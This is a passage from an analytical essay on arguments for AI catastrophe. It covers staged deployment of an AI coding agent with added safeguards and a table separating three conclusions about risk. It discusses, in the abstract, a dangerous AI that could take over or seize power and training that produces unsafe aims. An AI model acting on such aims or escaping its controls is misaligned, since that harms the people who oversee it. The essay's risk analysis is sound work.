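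Barrett and colleagues advise developers to move a decision into an easier row by working in small steps or releasing a system gradually. They tried this with a fictional robot company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. The team couldn't make a convincing case for the original plan, so it narrowed the agent's job, added safeguards and changed the question from whether to deploy the agent to whether to invest in more controls. For a dangerous AI, premise 3 would limit such steps to the period before the AI can take over.

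### Three conclusions and what each requires

People who discuss the first critical try often move between three conclusions without saying so.

| Conclusion | Unpredictability it needs | What must be added |
|---|---|---|
| Safety has not been shown | Tests and theory don't rule out an unacceptable failure rate | A standard for what counts as showing safety |
| The risk is too high to accept | The same | Reason to give the bad outcomes enough weight, and a comparison with the cost of waiting |
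| Catastrophe is likely | None, if other evidence supports a confident forecast of failure | Evidence that training usually produces unsafe aims, and that an AI with such aims would act on them and succeed |

Practical unpredictability is enough for the first two, and none of the three needs weak or strong emergence. The stronger the claims about behaviour in the last row get, the harder they are to combine with a claim of deep ignorance. Someone who says that nobody can form any reasonable expectation of what an AI would do has no grounds for saying that it would probably seize power.

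Premise 5 is only that failure is likely enough to matter, so it needs the middle conclusion. Amina could accept the premise with her 3.1% if she thought that risk was too high. The claim in the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is much stronger and depends mainly on the evidence about what training produces.
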